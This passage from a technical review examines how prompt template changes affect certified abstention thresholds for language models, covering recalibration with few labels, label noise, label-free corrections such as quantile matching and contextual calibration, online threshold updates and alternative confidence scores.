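Kotte calculates how much abstention lost accuracy alone makes unavoidable. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything and p the participation. The errors among the answers given make up at most αp of all questions, and the withheld answers can contain at most 1 − p errors. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

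1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With an error budget of 10%, a model that gets 20% of all questions wrong must abstain on at least 11% of them, however good its confidence scores are. Kotte checked this limit in 159 combinations of model, dataset and budget where the model's error rate (μ) exceeded the budget (α). The abstention rate never fell below the limit, either with the certified thresholds or with a selector given the correctness of each answer.

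The formula helps explain Qwen's recalibrated result under the reasoning template. At the old threshold, Qwen released about 54 right answers per 100 questions, so its accuracy under that template was at least 54%. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered at least 57% of the questions at the recalibrated risk of 6.7%, but it answered only 36%. At least 21 points of the lost participation therefore come from wrong answers ranked above right ones.

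Qwen and Gemma answered nothing on MMLU-Pro, the harder exam benchmark. Salem and colleagues attribute this to error rates above 56%, but by the same reasoning, high error rates are only part of the explanation. An error rate of 56% forces abstention on 51% of the questions, and the models could have answered the rest if their confidence scores had ranked the answers perfectly. Poor ranking must therefore account for much of the abstention.

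### One risk for everyone can hide a bad risk for some

The restored budget is an average over all the questions answered. In the 100-question example, 5 of the 80 answers are wrong. If 20 of the answers were about chemistry and 4 of the errors fell among them, the risk for chemistry would be 20%. A new template can also move errors from one subject to another without changing the overall risk, so a subject that was within the budget before may exceed it after recalibration.

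Salem and colleagues measured this on ARC Challenge without changing the template. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. With a single threshold, the risk in the worst-affected group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of the random splits, depending on the model and the mix of questions. These figures are high partly because the study defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which puts the low-confidence answers in one group. Risk might differ less between groups defined by subject or type of user.

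Salem and colleagues' remedy sets separate thresholds for the groups. It kept the worst group's violations at 1% to 2% for Qwen and Llama, but Qwen's participation fell from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%. They then tried a single threshold strict enough to give the same participation. It protected the groups about as well in five of six comparisons, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. An operator who needs every group within budget should expect to lose participation, in addition to any already lost because of the new template.

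### When no threshold passes

If every candidate threshold fails, the system abstains on everything. This happens often. With budgets from 5% to 20%, the most successful of Kotte's three main methods found a passing threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and budget.

Dong and Shinnou's method then reports that the risk level is "unattainable", which they describe as a limitation of the model and its uncertainty score. A shortage of labels may also be the cause. Wang, Ye and colleagues are more careful about their own method, noting that failing to certify a threshold does not show that it is unsafe.

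The operator can collect more labels, accept a larger budget or drop the new template. The old template with its old threshold is still as well certified as before, provided the questions and the model have not changed.

### Is the stated confidence level restored too?

The calibration rule is supposed to keep the true risk within budget with 95% probability. The closest evidence on whether it does comes from a test that Salem and colleagues ran without a template change, in which 9% to 11% of the splits went over budget. Possible causes include the uncorrected search, noise in the test half, and the use of a single pool of questions for both halves.

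The last two can produce violations even without any search. Suppose that at a single threshold, fixed in advance, the model answers 1,000 questions in the pool and gets 89 wrong, a risk of 8.9%, which is within the budget. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each random half contains 500 of those answers. The threshold passes calibration if the calibration half has at most 38 errors. The test half then has at least 51, which is more than 10%, so every pass counts as a violation. This happens in about 9% of random splits.

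If the two halves were independent samples from a large population with the same 8.9% risk, calibration would pass 17% of the time, the test half would exceed 10% equally often, and both would happen together in about 3% of cases. Noise in the test half produces some false violations by itself. Drawing both halves from one pool roughly triples them, because when fewer of the pool's errors land in the calibration half, more land in the test half.

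Salem and colleagues also ran their rule for Qwen with the failure probability halved to 0.025, and violations fell from 11.0% to 5.4%. In the calculation, the highest rate for any single threshold with 500 answers in each half falls from about 9% to about 6%. This agreement suggests that the way they counted violations explains most of the excess over 5%, though the search may well add to it. Testing this would require a separate test set and a corrected search.

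The excess is therefore weak evidence that recalibration falls short of its stated confidence. The uncorrected search is still a defect, because the proof of the 95% confidence level does not cover it. An earlier version of Kotte's software had the same defect. It searched the whole grid without stopping at the first failure, and Kotte reran all the results with the corrected rule. In the corrected runs, only 1 of 409 certified thresholds exceeded its error limit on test data, with an allowed failure probability of 10%. The bounds were deliberately cautious, and the runs included a data-extraction task with an error rate of about 3%, so this result is weak evidence about thresholds close to their limit.

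Fixed-sequence testing restores the proof, but it certifies nothing if its first threshold lets too few answers through. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies a system that silences false alarms in intensive care. The paper describes an earlier version that started from the strictest threshold and certified none of its 45 combinations of data split and budget. In 15 of 18 runs, that threshold silenced no alarms, so the upper bound on its error rate was 100% and the scan ended immediately.

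After a template change, a starting point chosen from the old scores could easily have the same defect. The operator can find a better one by running unlabelled questions under the new template and starting where the system would answer enough of them. The operator can also use a band of bounds that holds for all thresholds at once. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) computes such a band by simulating how the errors at neighbouring thresholds vary together. This can be much less conservative than dividing δ by the number of thresholds. The simulation relies on a large-sample approximation, so it suits an operator with many labels better than one with 50.

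The 95% covers all calibration runs, including those in which no threshold passes, so it does not mean that 95% of the thresholds that pass are safe. Wang, Ye and colleagues state that their own guarantee is not conditional on passing. If every threshold under a new template is over budget, calibration will fail at least 95% of the time, but any threshold that does pass will be unsafe. An operator who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes will eventually certify an unsafe threshold.

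Low participation also makes violations harder to interpret. The highest violation rate that Salem and colleagues report for a single threshold without any shift is 15%, for Gemma stored at 4-bit precision. That model answered only 5.8% of the questions, or about 34 in the test half, so four errors are enough to push its error rate above 10%.

### How many labelled examples does it take?

The 29 answers needed for a 10% budget are enough only if all are correct, and each error raises the number required. The table assumes a 5% failure probability. It converts answered examples into labelled questions at 36% participation, which is Qwen's level after recalibration under the reasoning template. The last column gives the chance that a threshold with a true risk of 5% passes.

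| Errors among the answers | Answered examples needed | Labelled questions at 36% participation | Chance of passing if true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 81 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 128 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 170 | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 212 | 47% |
| 12 | 191 | 531 | 84% |

The third column is an average, so with exactly 81 labelled questions, the model will answer fewer than 29 in almost half of all draws.

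With the minimum of 29 answers, a threshold with half the permitted risk passes less than a quarter of the time, because a single error makes it fail. For it to pass about five times in six, the operator needs 191 answers, which takes about 530 labelled questions at 36% participation. At Qwen's 87% participation under the default template, about 220 labelled questions would be enough. A template that damages the ranking therefore reduces the number of questions the system answers and increases the number of labels the operator needs to certify those answers.

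Salem and colleagues write that "a few hundred labeled examples" from the new template suffice. The table supports that as a rough figure, but they did not vary the number of labels in the template experiment. Their closest evidence is a curve for a change of dataset, where they moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge and calibrated it either on ARC Challenge labels alone or on those labels pooled with the MMLU-Pro ones.

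| ARC Challenge labels | Participation, new labels alone | Participation, pooled with old labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 50 labels, the average participation of 27.7% combines very different outcomes. To pass, a threshold must let through at least 29 of the 50 answers (58%) with no errors. The average therefore implies that about half of the calibrations, or more, found no threshold, while the rest let the model answer most of the questions. Labels beyond the first 250 raise participation only slightly. For a template under which the model can safely answer only a third of the questions, the whole curve would shift towards larger numbers of labels.

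Pooling helped only when new labels were very scarce. Llama makes far more errors on MMLU-Pro, so the old examples kept the threshold too strict. After a template change, pooling could instead make the threshold too loose and exceed the budget, because Qwen's examples from the default template would make its scores under the reasoning template look more reliable than they are. A bound computed on a mixture of two templates is not guaranteed to hold for either one alone.

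### Old questions can be used again

Recalibration usually takes less work than it appears from these numbers. Changing the template doesn't change the correct answers, so an operator who kept the old calibration questions can run them under the new template and check the model's new answers against the same key. For multiple-choice questions, almost all the remaining work is computation. Salem and colleagues report two to four hours on a single A100 graphics processor to collect the scores for one model and dataset, and about five minutes for the calibration and evaluation.

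Rerunning the same questions also gives the paired results needed to test whether confidence simply fell. But the old questions have to resemble those people ask now, and nobody should have used them to write or tune the new template. If a developer adjusts the wording until the model gets the calibration questions right, those questions become easier for the model than future ones.

Free-text answers need to be graded again because the model may phrase them differently under the new template. Dong and Shinnou automate this grading on TriviaQA by counting an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.6. The guarantee therefore covers errors as defined by the similarity measure, which might count a sentence as correct despite a wrong date, or count a right answer as wrong because it sits inside a long explanation. A template that makes answers longer could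 change the measured risk even if the answers are just as accurate, so the operator should check a sample of the grades by hand under each template.

### What happens when some labels are wrong

Salem and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping a randomly chosen share of Qwen's calibration labels on ARC Challenge, so that some right answers counted as wrong and vice versa.

| Labels flipped | Risk | Participation | Splits over budget |
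|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 11% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 83.0% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 56.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 0% |

The system becomes more cautious because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, so the flips create more apparent errors than they hide. If the true risk is r and a share η of the labels flips, the expected error rate in the calibration data is

r + η(1 − 2r)

With r = 7% and η = 5%, this comes to 11.3%, which is over budget. With η = 10%, even a set of entirely correct answers appears to be 10% wrong, so a threshold can pass only by luck.

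Salem and colleagues conclude that label noise leads to abstention and leaves the risk within budget. This holds for random flips in both directions, but real grading errors often run in one direction. If a lenient grader accepts a third of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a true risk of 12% is measured as 8%. If the budget is between those two figures, a threshold with that risk will pass calibration given enough examples, and the system will be certified even though it exceeds its budget. More labels from the same grader make this outcome more likely.

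### Choosing the best of several templates

Operators often try several templates and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions. If they calibrate all of them on the same examples, the 95% confidence level no longer applies to the template they choose. Suppose each of five templates has a threshold that is slightly over budget and passes by chance 5% of the time. If the five results were independent, at least one would pass 23% of the time. Shared questions make the results correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but the only guaranteed upper limit is 25%. Choosing the template with the highest participation also favours false passes, because an unsafe threshold lets through more answers than a safe one.

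*CascadeFilter* (2026) solves the same problem for a data-filtering system with two thresholds. It arranges the candidates in tracks, divides δ equally among the tracks and runs fixed-sequence testing on each. If each template forms one track, with its thresholds ordered from strict to loose, five templates get a failure probability of 0.01 each. The operator can choose any template and threshold that passed, for any reason, and the 95% confidence still holds. A threshold with no errors among its accepted answers needs 44 such answers to pass, up from 29 for a single template. Dividing δ among all 500 combinations of five templates and 100 thresholds would raise the requirement to 88.

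The alternative is to pick the template on one set of labelled questions and calibrate it on another. The chosen template then needs only 29 error-free answers, and the operator can test any number of wordings on the first set. This suits an operator who has plenty of labelled questions. With only a few hundred, the correction is usually better, because getting 15 more answers per template is less of a burden than setting aside half of the data.

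## Can the threshold be corrected without new labels?

Choosing a new threshold requires labelled answers produced under the new template, and an operator may not have any. The old calibration questions may be lost or out of date, or the answers may be free text that only a specialist can grade. Unlabelled questions are easier to get, because a deployed system receives them all the time. Several methods use them, or the old labelled examples, to correct the threshold or the confidence scores it is applied to, but each relies on an assumption about what the template changed in place of the missing labels.

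### Quantile matching

The simplest way to adjust the threshold without labels is to keep the share of questions answered the same. If the system answered 87% of questions under the old threshold, the operator runs unlabelled questions under the new template and sets the new threshold at the score that 87% of them reach. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error in that share is about one percentage point.

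Choosing the new threshold to keep participation the same is exactly right for a level shift, because the same answers are then accepted. The operator can check for a level shift without labels by running the same questions under both templates and comparing the answers and their ranking by confidence.

When the ranking or the answers change, matching participation can lock in a high risk. The clearest case in Salem and colleagues' data is Qwen3-4B under the reasoning template, which released 13.7 wrong answers per 100 questions at the old threshold. To restore its original participation of 86.9%, the operator would have to lower the threshold, which keeps all of those errors. Even if every additional answer were right, the risk would be

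13.7 / 86.9 = 15.8%

so quantile matching would exceed the 10% budget by at least half.

The reported averages suggest that quantile matching would have done better in the other five combinations of model and template. Llama-3.1-8B had an average risk of 9.9% under the formal template, and matching would have brought it below 8%. Under the reasoning template, matching would have raised Llama's risk from 4.3% to about 9% if the extra answers were wrong as often as those that recalibration let in. The extra answers are less confident than those, so the true figure could well be over budget. The same estimate for Gemma-3-4B is 8%. Quantile matching is therefore a reasonable way to recover answers when a threshold has become too cautious, but the operator could not have told from the unlabelled scores that Qwen was different.

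### Estimating the template's bias towards certain answers

Contextual calibration corrects the option probabilities instead of the threshold. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues replace the question with a content-free string, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each option. Any difference between these probabilities must come from the template, the worked examples or the model itself. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

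Batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed, estimates the preference from real unlabelled questions. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) gives both corrections in the same notation. For a question x, an option k and a prompt context C, the model's answer is the option with the highest value of

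contextual calibration: P(k | x, C) / P(k | N/A, C)

batch calibration: P(k | x, C) / [(1/M) · Σ_i P(k | x_i, C)]

where x₁ to x_M are the unlabelled questions. Suppose GPT-3 rates a review as 60% positive and 40% negative under the film-review prompt. Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer changes to negative.

Unlike quantile matching, these corrections can undo a template change that multiplies each option's weight by its own factor, the same for every question, as in the earlier example where the new template tripled the weight of B. The content-free input gets the same factors, so the division cancels them, and after rescaling to a sum of one, the corrected scores are identical under both templates. A threshold chosen on corrected scores under the old template would then still be valid. Batch calibration has the same property if the operator subtracts each option's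 average log-probability, as Zhou and colleagues do.

The assumption fails if the template's effect depends on the question, for example because an instruction to reason makes the model less accurate on some questions and more accurate on others. Contextual calibration also relies on "N/A" being a neutral input, which it may not be. In a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt with "N/A" in both places biases the model towards "yes", presumably because the two strings match. On that task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81% to 57%, while batch calibration raised it slightly, to 82%. Batch calibration assumes that the right answers are spread evenly over the options, so if most of them are "no", it removes a correct preference for "no".

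Both methods can improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points from contextual calibration. Across 15 prompt formats for film reviews, it also raised the average and worst accuracy and narrowed the spread between formats. Batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 language tasks from 66% to 74%, and about ten unlabelled examples gave most of the benefit. It also helped with all ten templates that Zhou and colleagues tried on one of the tasks, although some templates remained better than others.

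Newer results are less encouraging for four-option multiple-choice questions, the format of ARC Challenge. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B. On yes-or-no questions, each raised the base model's accuracy by 6 to 27 points. On four-option exam questions, contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points, and batch calibration changed it by less than one point. The instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what an operator would deploy, lost at most 1.7 points with contextual calibration.

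Bhatt and Ivanova's own method also subtracts average log-probabilities, but computes them on a labelled set in which each answer is correct equally often. They applied averages from one prompt format to another, and in only 65 of 624 pairings the transferred correction kept at least 80% of the benefit of one estimated under the target format. An operator who uses such a correction therefore has to re-estimate it for every template.

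These methods do not limit the risk. They aim to pick better answers, and Zhao and colleagues state that their goal is distinct from matching confidence to accuracy. Their formula passes the divided probabilities through a softmax, which doesn't change which answer wins but compresses the confidence. With two options and no bias, an answer with a probability of 1 comes out at 0.88, so a threshold of 0.90 would reject everything. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that a related method, which estimates the bias from the worked examples in the prompt, raised the average calibration error of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 25.7% to 27.8%.

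### Using the labels already in the prompt

If a template contains worked examples, it comes with a few labels. The model predicts each example's answer from the text before it, and comparing these predictions with the labels shows how often its confidence is justified under this template. Dhar and colleagues trained a small network, CalibFormer, to estimate from these comparisons the probability that the model's answer to the actual question is right. The network's inputs include the model's top two probabilities at each example and whether the model's previous prediction was right.

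They trained it on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on new models and tasks. With randomly chosen examples, the average calibration error fell from 25.7% to 7.2% for Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the gain comes from the labels, since just fitting a single temperature to the worked examples lowered Phi-4-mini's error to 9.1%.

If the confidence score were perfectly calibrated, an operator could calculate the risk without new labels, as one minus the average confidence of the accepted answers. Any remaining calibration error makes this estimate less reliable. When calibration error is measured in bins and the threshold falls at the edge of a bin, the estimate can be off by as much as the calibration error divided by participation. With a calibration error of 7.2% and a participation of 80%, that is nine percentage points, so an estimated risk of 5%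 could really be 14%. The operator also cannot measure the calibration error on their own questions without labels. Dhar and colleagues note that their method has no theoretical guarantee, and it works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers.

### Reweighting the old examples

Importance weighting keeps the old labelled examples but counts some of them more than others. If the new setting has twice as many chemistry questions as the old one, each old chemistry question counts double. The weight of an example with input x is the likelihood ratio

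w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and the estimated risk at a threshold is the total weight of the wrong answers above it, divided by the total weight of all the answers above it. This is correct if the probability of an error given x is the same in both settings.

For a template change, the result depends on what the operator counts as the input:

- If x is the question alone, nothing about x has changed. Every weight is 1, and the method returns the old threshold.
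- If x includes the template, the old data contain no examples of the new prompts. The ratio has a zero in the denominator for every new prompt, so it is undefined.
- If x is the confidence score, the ratio usually exists, but the method then assumes that a given score means the same error rate under both templates. In the 100-question example with the damaged ranking, it estimates a risk of 7.2% at the old threshold, when the true risk is 18.5%.

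*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for changes in the questions. The method converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier learns to tell the old questions from unlabelled new ones, and its output gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio. The method then gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones when it sets the cut-off for its prediction sets.

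They tested it with 16 open models on exam questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another in all 272 combinations. Ordinary conformal prediction was set to include the right answer 90% of the time, but for several models it fell short in more than half of the combinations. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the prediction sets somewhat larger. They used the same prompting strategy throughout and left paraphrased and restyled prompts to future work.

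Embedding the whole prompt, including the template, would not extend the method to template changes, because the classifier could then separate old prompts from new ones perfectly and every old example would get a weight near zero. In ordinary weighted conformal prediction, the new question would get almost all the weight, so the prediction set would include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new question's weight with the largest weight among the old examples. Their method then divides all the weights by their sum, so if the old weights were equally small, it would return the uncorrected cut-off with no sign of a problem.

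Reweighting old examples is a weak substitute for new labels, even for a change of questions. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama's threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge, weighting the old examples by an estimated likelihood ratio raised participation by only nine percentage points, to 37.8%. With 500 new labels, participation was about twice as high.

### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

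Some systems get feedback soon after each decision on whether it was right, for instance when a customer reopens a support ticket. Online methods use this feedback to adjust the threshold continuously. The feedback supplies the labels these methods need, so nobody has to collect them before launch.

PromptShift-CRC, by Opoku and Banahene, sets an upper limit before each decision on a risk score that becomes known afterwards, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The limit is a high quantile of past risk scores. Write err_t = 1 if the risk score at step t exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The method then updates the level that determines the quantile:

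α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

After a miss, the level drops and the next limit is more cautious. After a success, it rises slightly. The step size γ determines how fast this happens. Whatever the sequence of questions or templates, the average miss rate over T steps satisfies

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (T · γ)

This bound applies a 2021 result by Gibbs and Candès to the new method. It doesn't require exchangeability, so it covers unannounced template changes, but it is loose until there have been many steps. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.91 after 100 steps, which rules out almost nothing. After 1,000 steps it is 0.91/10, or about 0.09, so the average miss rate could still be as high as 19%. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 9,100 steps. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the limit swing more after each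 result.

Opoku and Banahene found no consistent gain over simpler methods from PromptShift-CRC's other feature, which gives extra weight to similar past prompts. In simulated streams, removing the online update raised the miss rate from 9.0% to 21.4% just after a shift. At the same average limit, the full method's miss rate differed from that of a plain window of recent cases by at most about half a percentage point, and was sometimes worse. Each question-answering test used one fixed template, and the similarity measure used only the text of the question. After a template change, the method would therefore give extra weight to old cases with similar questions, even though their scores came from the previous template, while a short window would drop those cases as new ones arrived.

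The bound also applies to the rate of misses over all steps, including those where the system abstained, which is not the error rate an operator of an abstaining system cares about. On MMLU, every online method reached its 10% target, but the decision rule called for intervention on at least 99.9% of the questions, so the model would have answered almost none of them.

The update also needs a result for every step, and abstained questions may never get one, because nobody can report that an answer was wrong if there was no answer. One way around this is to update only after answers. Let θ be the confidence threshold, S_t = 1 if the system answers, and E_t = 1 if the answer is wrong:

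θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ · S_t · (E_t − α)

Because confidence never exceeds 1, the threshold can rise only slightly above 1 before the system stops answering. Adding up the updates then limits the number of errors among N answers:

errors ≤ αN + (1 + γ(1 − α) − θ₁) / γ

With a starting threshold of 0.70 and γ = 0.01, this allows at most 31 errors over the budget, so the risk after 1,000 answers is at most 13.1%. The bound applies to the error rate among answers, but it requires a label for every answer. If the threshold passes 1, the system abstains on everything, so it gets no more labels and cannot recover by itself.

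### Monitoring without labels

An operator without labels can still monitor the distribution of scores. If it changes after a new template goes live, the old guarantee no longer applies. The change is a good reason to recalibrate, but the operator cannot tell from it whether the risk went up or down. For example, Salem and colleagues' reasoning template lowered participation for all three models but raised the risk only for Qwen.

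An unchanged score distribution is even weaker evidence. Suppose a new template in the 100-question example leaves the number of answers at each score unchanged but swaps the error counts of the top and bottom groups, so that 8 of the 50 most confident answers are wrong instead of 1. The risk at a threshold of 0.70 rises from 6.25% to 15%, but a monitor that tracks only the scores would not detect the increase.

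Monitoring the questions does not help either. Opoku and Banahene tried to predict misses from how much the current prompt differs from past ones. The AUROC was 0.51 on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and 0.43 and 0.44 in two tests on prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text. In those two tests, the most unusual prompts had fewer misses than the rest.

Comparing the two templates question by question gives more information. The operator runs the same unlabelled questions under both and counts those that the system answers under the new template but either withheld or answered differently under the old one. Let d be their share of all questions. Every other accepted answer is one that the system also released under the old template, so any error there is an old error. Therefore

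risk′ ≤ (risk × participation + d) / participation′

This requires spare room in the old budget, but no assumption about level shifts or option biases. Suppose the operator calibrated to a budget of 7%, participation is 80% under both templates, and 10 of 1,000 unlabelled questions count towards d. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on d is 1.7%, so the new risk is at most (5.6 + 1.7)/80, or 9.1%. The old threshold's risk guarantee and the bound on d each hold with 95% confidence, so the bound on the new risk holds with at least 90% confidence.

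For Qwen under the reasoning template, d must have been at least 7 questions in 100, so this comparison would have raised an alarm. It can also raise false alarms, because a template that turns many wrong answers into right ones also produces a large d. The operator can tell real alarms from false ones by grading a random sample of the answers that count towards d, since only those answers can add errors.

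## Would another way of measuring confidence avoid the problem?

Salem and colleagues set their thresholds on the highest option probability, which takes little compute to obtain but depends directly on the text before the answer. An operator could instead ask the model how sure it is, compare several answers, train a separate score, or let the model decide when to abstain. Nobody appears to have tested, for any of these methods, whether a threshold chosen under one template keeps the same risk under a new instruction template. Most of the studies measured how much the scores change, but not the risk.

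### Asking the model for a number

*I-CALM* tested GPT-4o mini on the 14,267 factual questions in PopQA, asking it to state its confidence in each answer. Four wordings of the request gave almost the same results. The error rate over all questions was 62% each time, and the Brier score of the stated confidence stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. Changing the confidence scale also made little difference, with calibration error ranging from 0.38 to 0.41 across scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100 and 0% to 100%.

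This is good evidence that mild rewording doesn't change one model's average calibration on one set of questions. It is weaker evidence about a threshold, because the average can stay the same while different questions get the high scores. All four wordings also kept the same reply layout, so the test didn't cover larger edits, such as replacing the number with a phrase, which changed stated confidence more in Xia and colleagues' robustness tests. The calibration error also stayed high, near 0.4, which means that the stated numbers were far from the model's accuracy.

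In a second test, GPT-4o mini answered multiple-choice questions from nine MMLU-Pro subjects under five wordings. In law, the calibration error ranged from 0.436 to 0.473 for stated confidence and from 0.231 to 0.407 for the probability of the chosen letter. Stated confidence looks steadier here, but the letter-probability figures are doubtful. With 61% of the answers wrong, the Brier score can be at most about 0.54 if the calibration error is 0.26 or less, but the paper gives 0.55 to 0.57 for four of the five wordings. In history, the calibration error of stated confidence varied more, from 0.279 to 0.352.

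*Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of stated scores. Correlation does not measure whether the scores are at the same level. If the second wording lowered every score by 0.1, the correlation would be 1, but a threshold of 0.90 would withhold every answer that scored between 0.90 and 0.99 under the first wording.

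Another weakness of stated confidence is that models tend to repeat a few high numbers. If a model gives "0.95" for half of its answers and a new prompt wording changes those to "0.90", a threshold of 0.95 rejects all of them.

### Averaging over templates

Some systems sample several answers to a question and use the share that agree as the confidence score. Drawing more samples under one template shows more precisely how the model answers under that template, but not how it answers under others. Averaging over several templates makes the score less dependent on each one.

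In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text whether an input was unsafe, using 15 prompts that all required the label as the first token. Across the prompts, the probability of "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark.

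Suppose the scores for one question under different wordings behave like independent draws with standard deviation σ. The averages from two separate sets of K wordings then typically differ by

σ · √(2/K)

With σ = 0.20, this is 0.28 for single prompts and 0.07 for sets of 15. Replacing one wording in a set of K usually matters even less, because it moves the average by only 1/K of the difference between the old and new scores.

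Real prompt wordings are not independent, so averaging confidence over a set of prompts does not remove a shift that the whole set has in common. If every old prompt calls for a single letter and every new prompt calls for reasoning first, the two averages will still differ by whatever shift that change causes. Weng and colleagues' pool included prompts that required a bare label, prompts that allowed a short explanation after the label, and prompts that allowed a continuation in a set format. Differences between these three kinds made up 13% of the variance across prompts, and averaging over prompts of only one kind does not reduce that part.

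Averaging probabilities across prompts also reduces overconfidence. Weng and colleagues scored the probabilities by negative log-likelihood, which gives a penalty of −log p when the model assigns probability p to the right label. If one prompt gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the two penalties average 1.20, but the penalty for the averaged probability of 0.5 is only 0.69. The penalty for the averaged probability can never be higher than the prompts' average penalty. In the experiment, it was lower than the best single prompt's penalty on 13 of 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

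Averaging across prompts requires one model call per prompt for every question, both in calibration and in use. Small sets gave most of the benefit, with three, five and seven prompts recovering 60%, 76% and 83% of the improvement from all 15. A system that already samples several answers may need few extra calls. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six samples from one wording of a question with one sample from each of six paraphrases. It reports that using paraphrases separated right answers from wrong ones better without lowering accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies models that control robots, calibration error generally fell as more rephrased instructions were included in the average.

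None of these studies set a threshold on one set of templates and measured the risk on another. Weng and colleagues came closest, by moving thresholds between benchmarks. They chose thresholds that would flag at most 5% of safe inputs on one benchmark. On new data from the same benchmark, the 15-prompt average flagged 6.0% of safe inputs. On the second benchmark it flagged 17.4%, no better than two single prompts, which flagged 16.2% and 17.4%. The data changed, but the prompts changed only slightly, to mention a text query included in the second benchmark's inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence about template changes, but it shows that a steadier score can still have the wrong threshold.

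Disagreement between the templates could itself serve as a warning sign. Weng and colleagues also tested this and found that models were wrong more often on inputs whose scores varied more across prompts, but the variation was a mediocre basis for abstention. When they compared error rates as participation rose from 50% to 100%, a score based on the averaged probability did best on 11 of the 14 pairs, and the variation between prompts did best on only two. Kumar and colleagues found that an agreement score over five prompts ranked answers better than the alternatives they tried, but they warn that its reliability depends on the model and dataset.

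### Errors that every template shares

If the model gives the same wrong answer under every template, that answer gets the maximum confidence score, and no threshold can remove it without also removing every other unanimous answer. Suppose five templates agree on 60 of 100 questions and 9 of those 60 answers are wrong. The strictest threshold available then has a risk of 15%. If answers with less agreement are wrong at least as often, no threshold meets a 10% budget. With five templates, a yes-or-no question also has only three possible scores, 3/5, 4/5 and 5/5, so the operator has little room to adjust the threshold.

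*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied a related problem, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time it responds to one prompt. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their consistent errors were just as frequent or more frequent. All four kinds of error detector in the study had serious trouble detecting consistent errors. Evidence from a second model helped, because different models often make different consistent errors. Rewording a prompt is a smaller change than switching models, so there is reason to expect that averaging over templates would still miss many of these errors.

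### Learned scores

The combined score that Saeed and colleagues tested in SHIFT-JEV comes from a logistic regression that uses several signals to predict whether an answer is wrong. On Qwen3-0.6B, with a single threshold set on the pooled calibration tasks, it exceeded the 10% budget in 5 of 27 tests, compared with 15 for the highest option probability alone.

The learned score did better because a single threshold suited more of the test sets, not because it ranked the answers better. Within each test set, the two scores ranked the answers almost equally well, with average heights of the risk–participation curve of 0.228 and 0.229. A probability of 0.60 means something different when there are two options than when there are 77, and the learned score takes the number of options into account. A new template does not change the number of options, so this advantage may not carry over to template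 changes.

Only three of the nine altered test sets, the ones with edited option lists, change the format of the prompt. When confidence was measured by the highest option probability, risk exceeded the budget on five of the nine sets in each training run, so at least two of the five failures did not involve a format change. In the one training run with separate results for the three format changes, the learned score's risk on the smaller model was 9.6% with rotated options, 6.5% with a near-duplicate option added and 10.2% with paraphrased labels, so even a change of labels was enough to use up the budget.

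Saeed and colleagues also added two signals that look well suited to template changes. One is the total probability on valid option labels, which falls if the model is about to write something else. The other is how much the probabilities change when the options are rotated, which they used only for the smaller model. With the pooled threshold, adding these signals raised the number of violations from 5 to 8 on the smaller model and left it at 3 on the larger one. These results are a fair test of the signals on those test sets, but they don't show how well the signals handle template changes. The instruction and the answer marker were the same in every test, so the first signal had little of the change it was meant to detect.

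The learned score also depended on fine-tuning. On the original Qwen models, no threshold passed at a 10% budget when the learned score included the extra signals. With the highest option probability as the score, each model had a passing threshold, but the smaller model exceeded the budget seven times.

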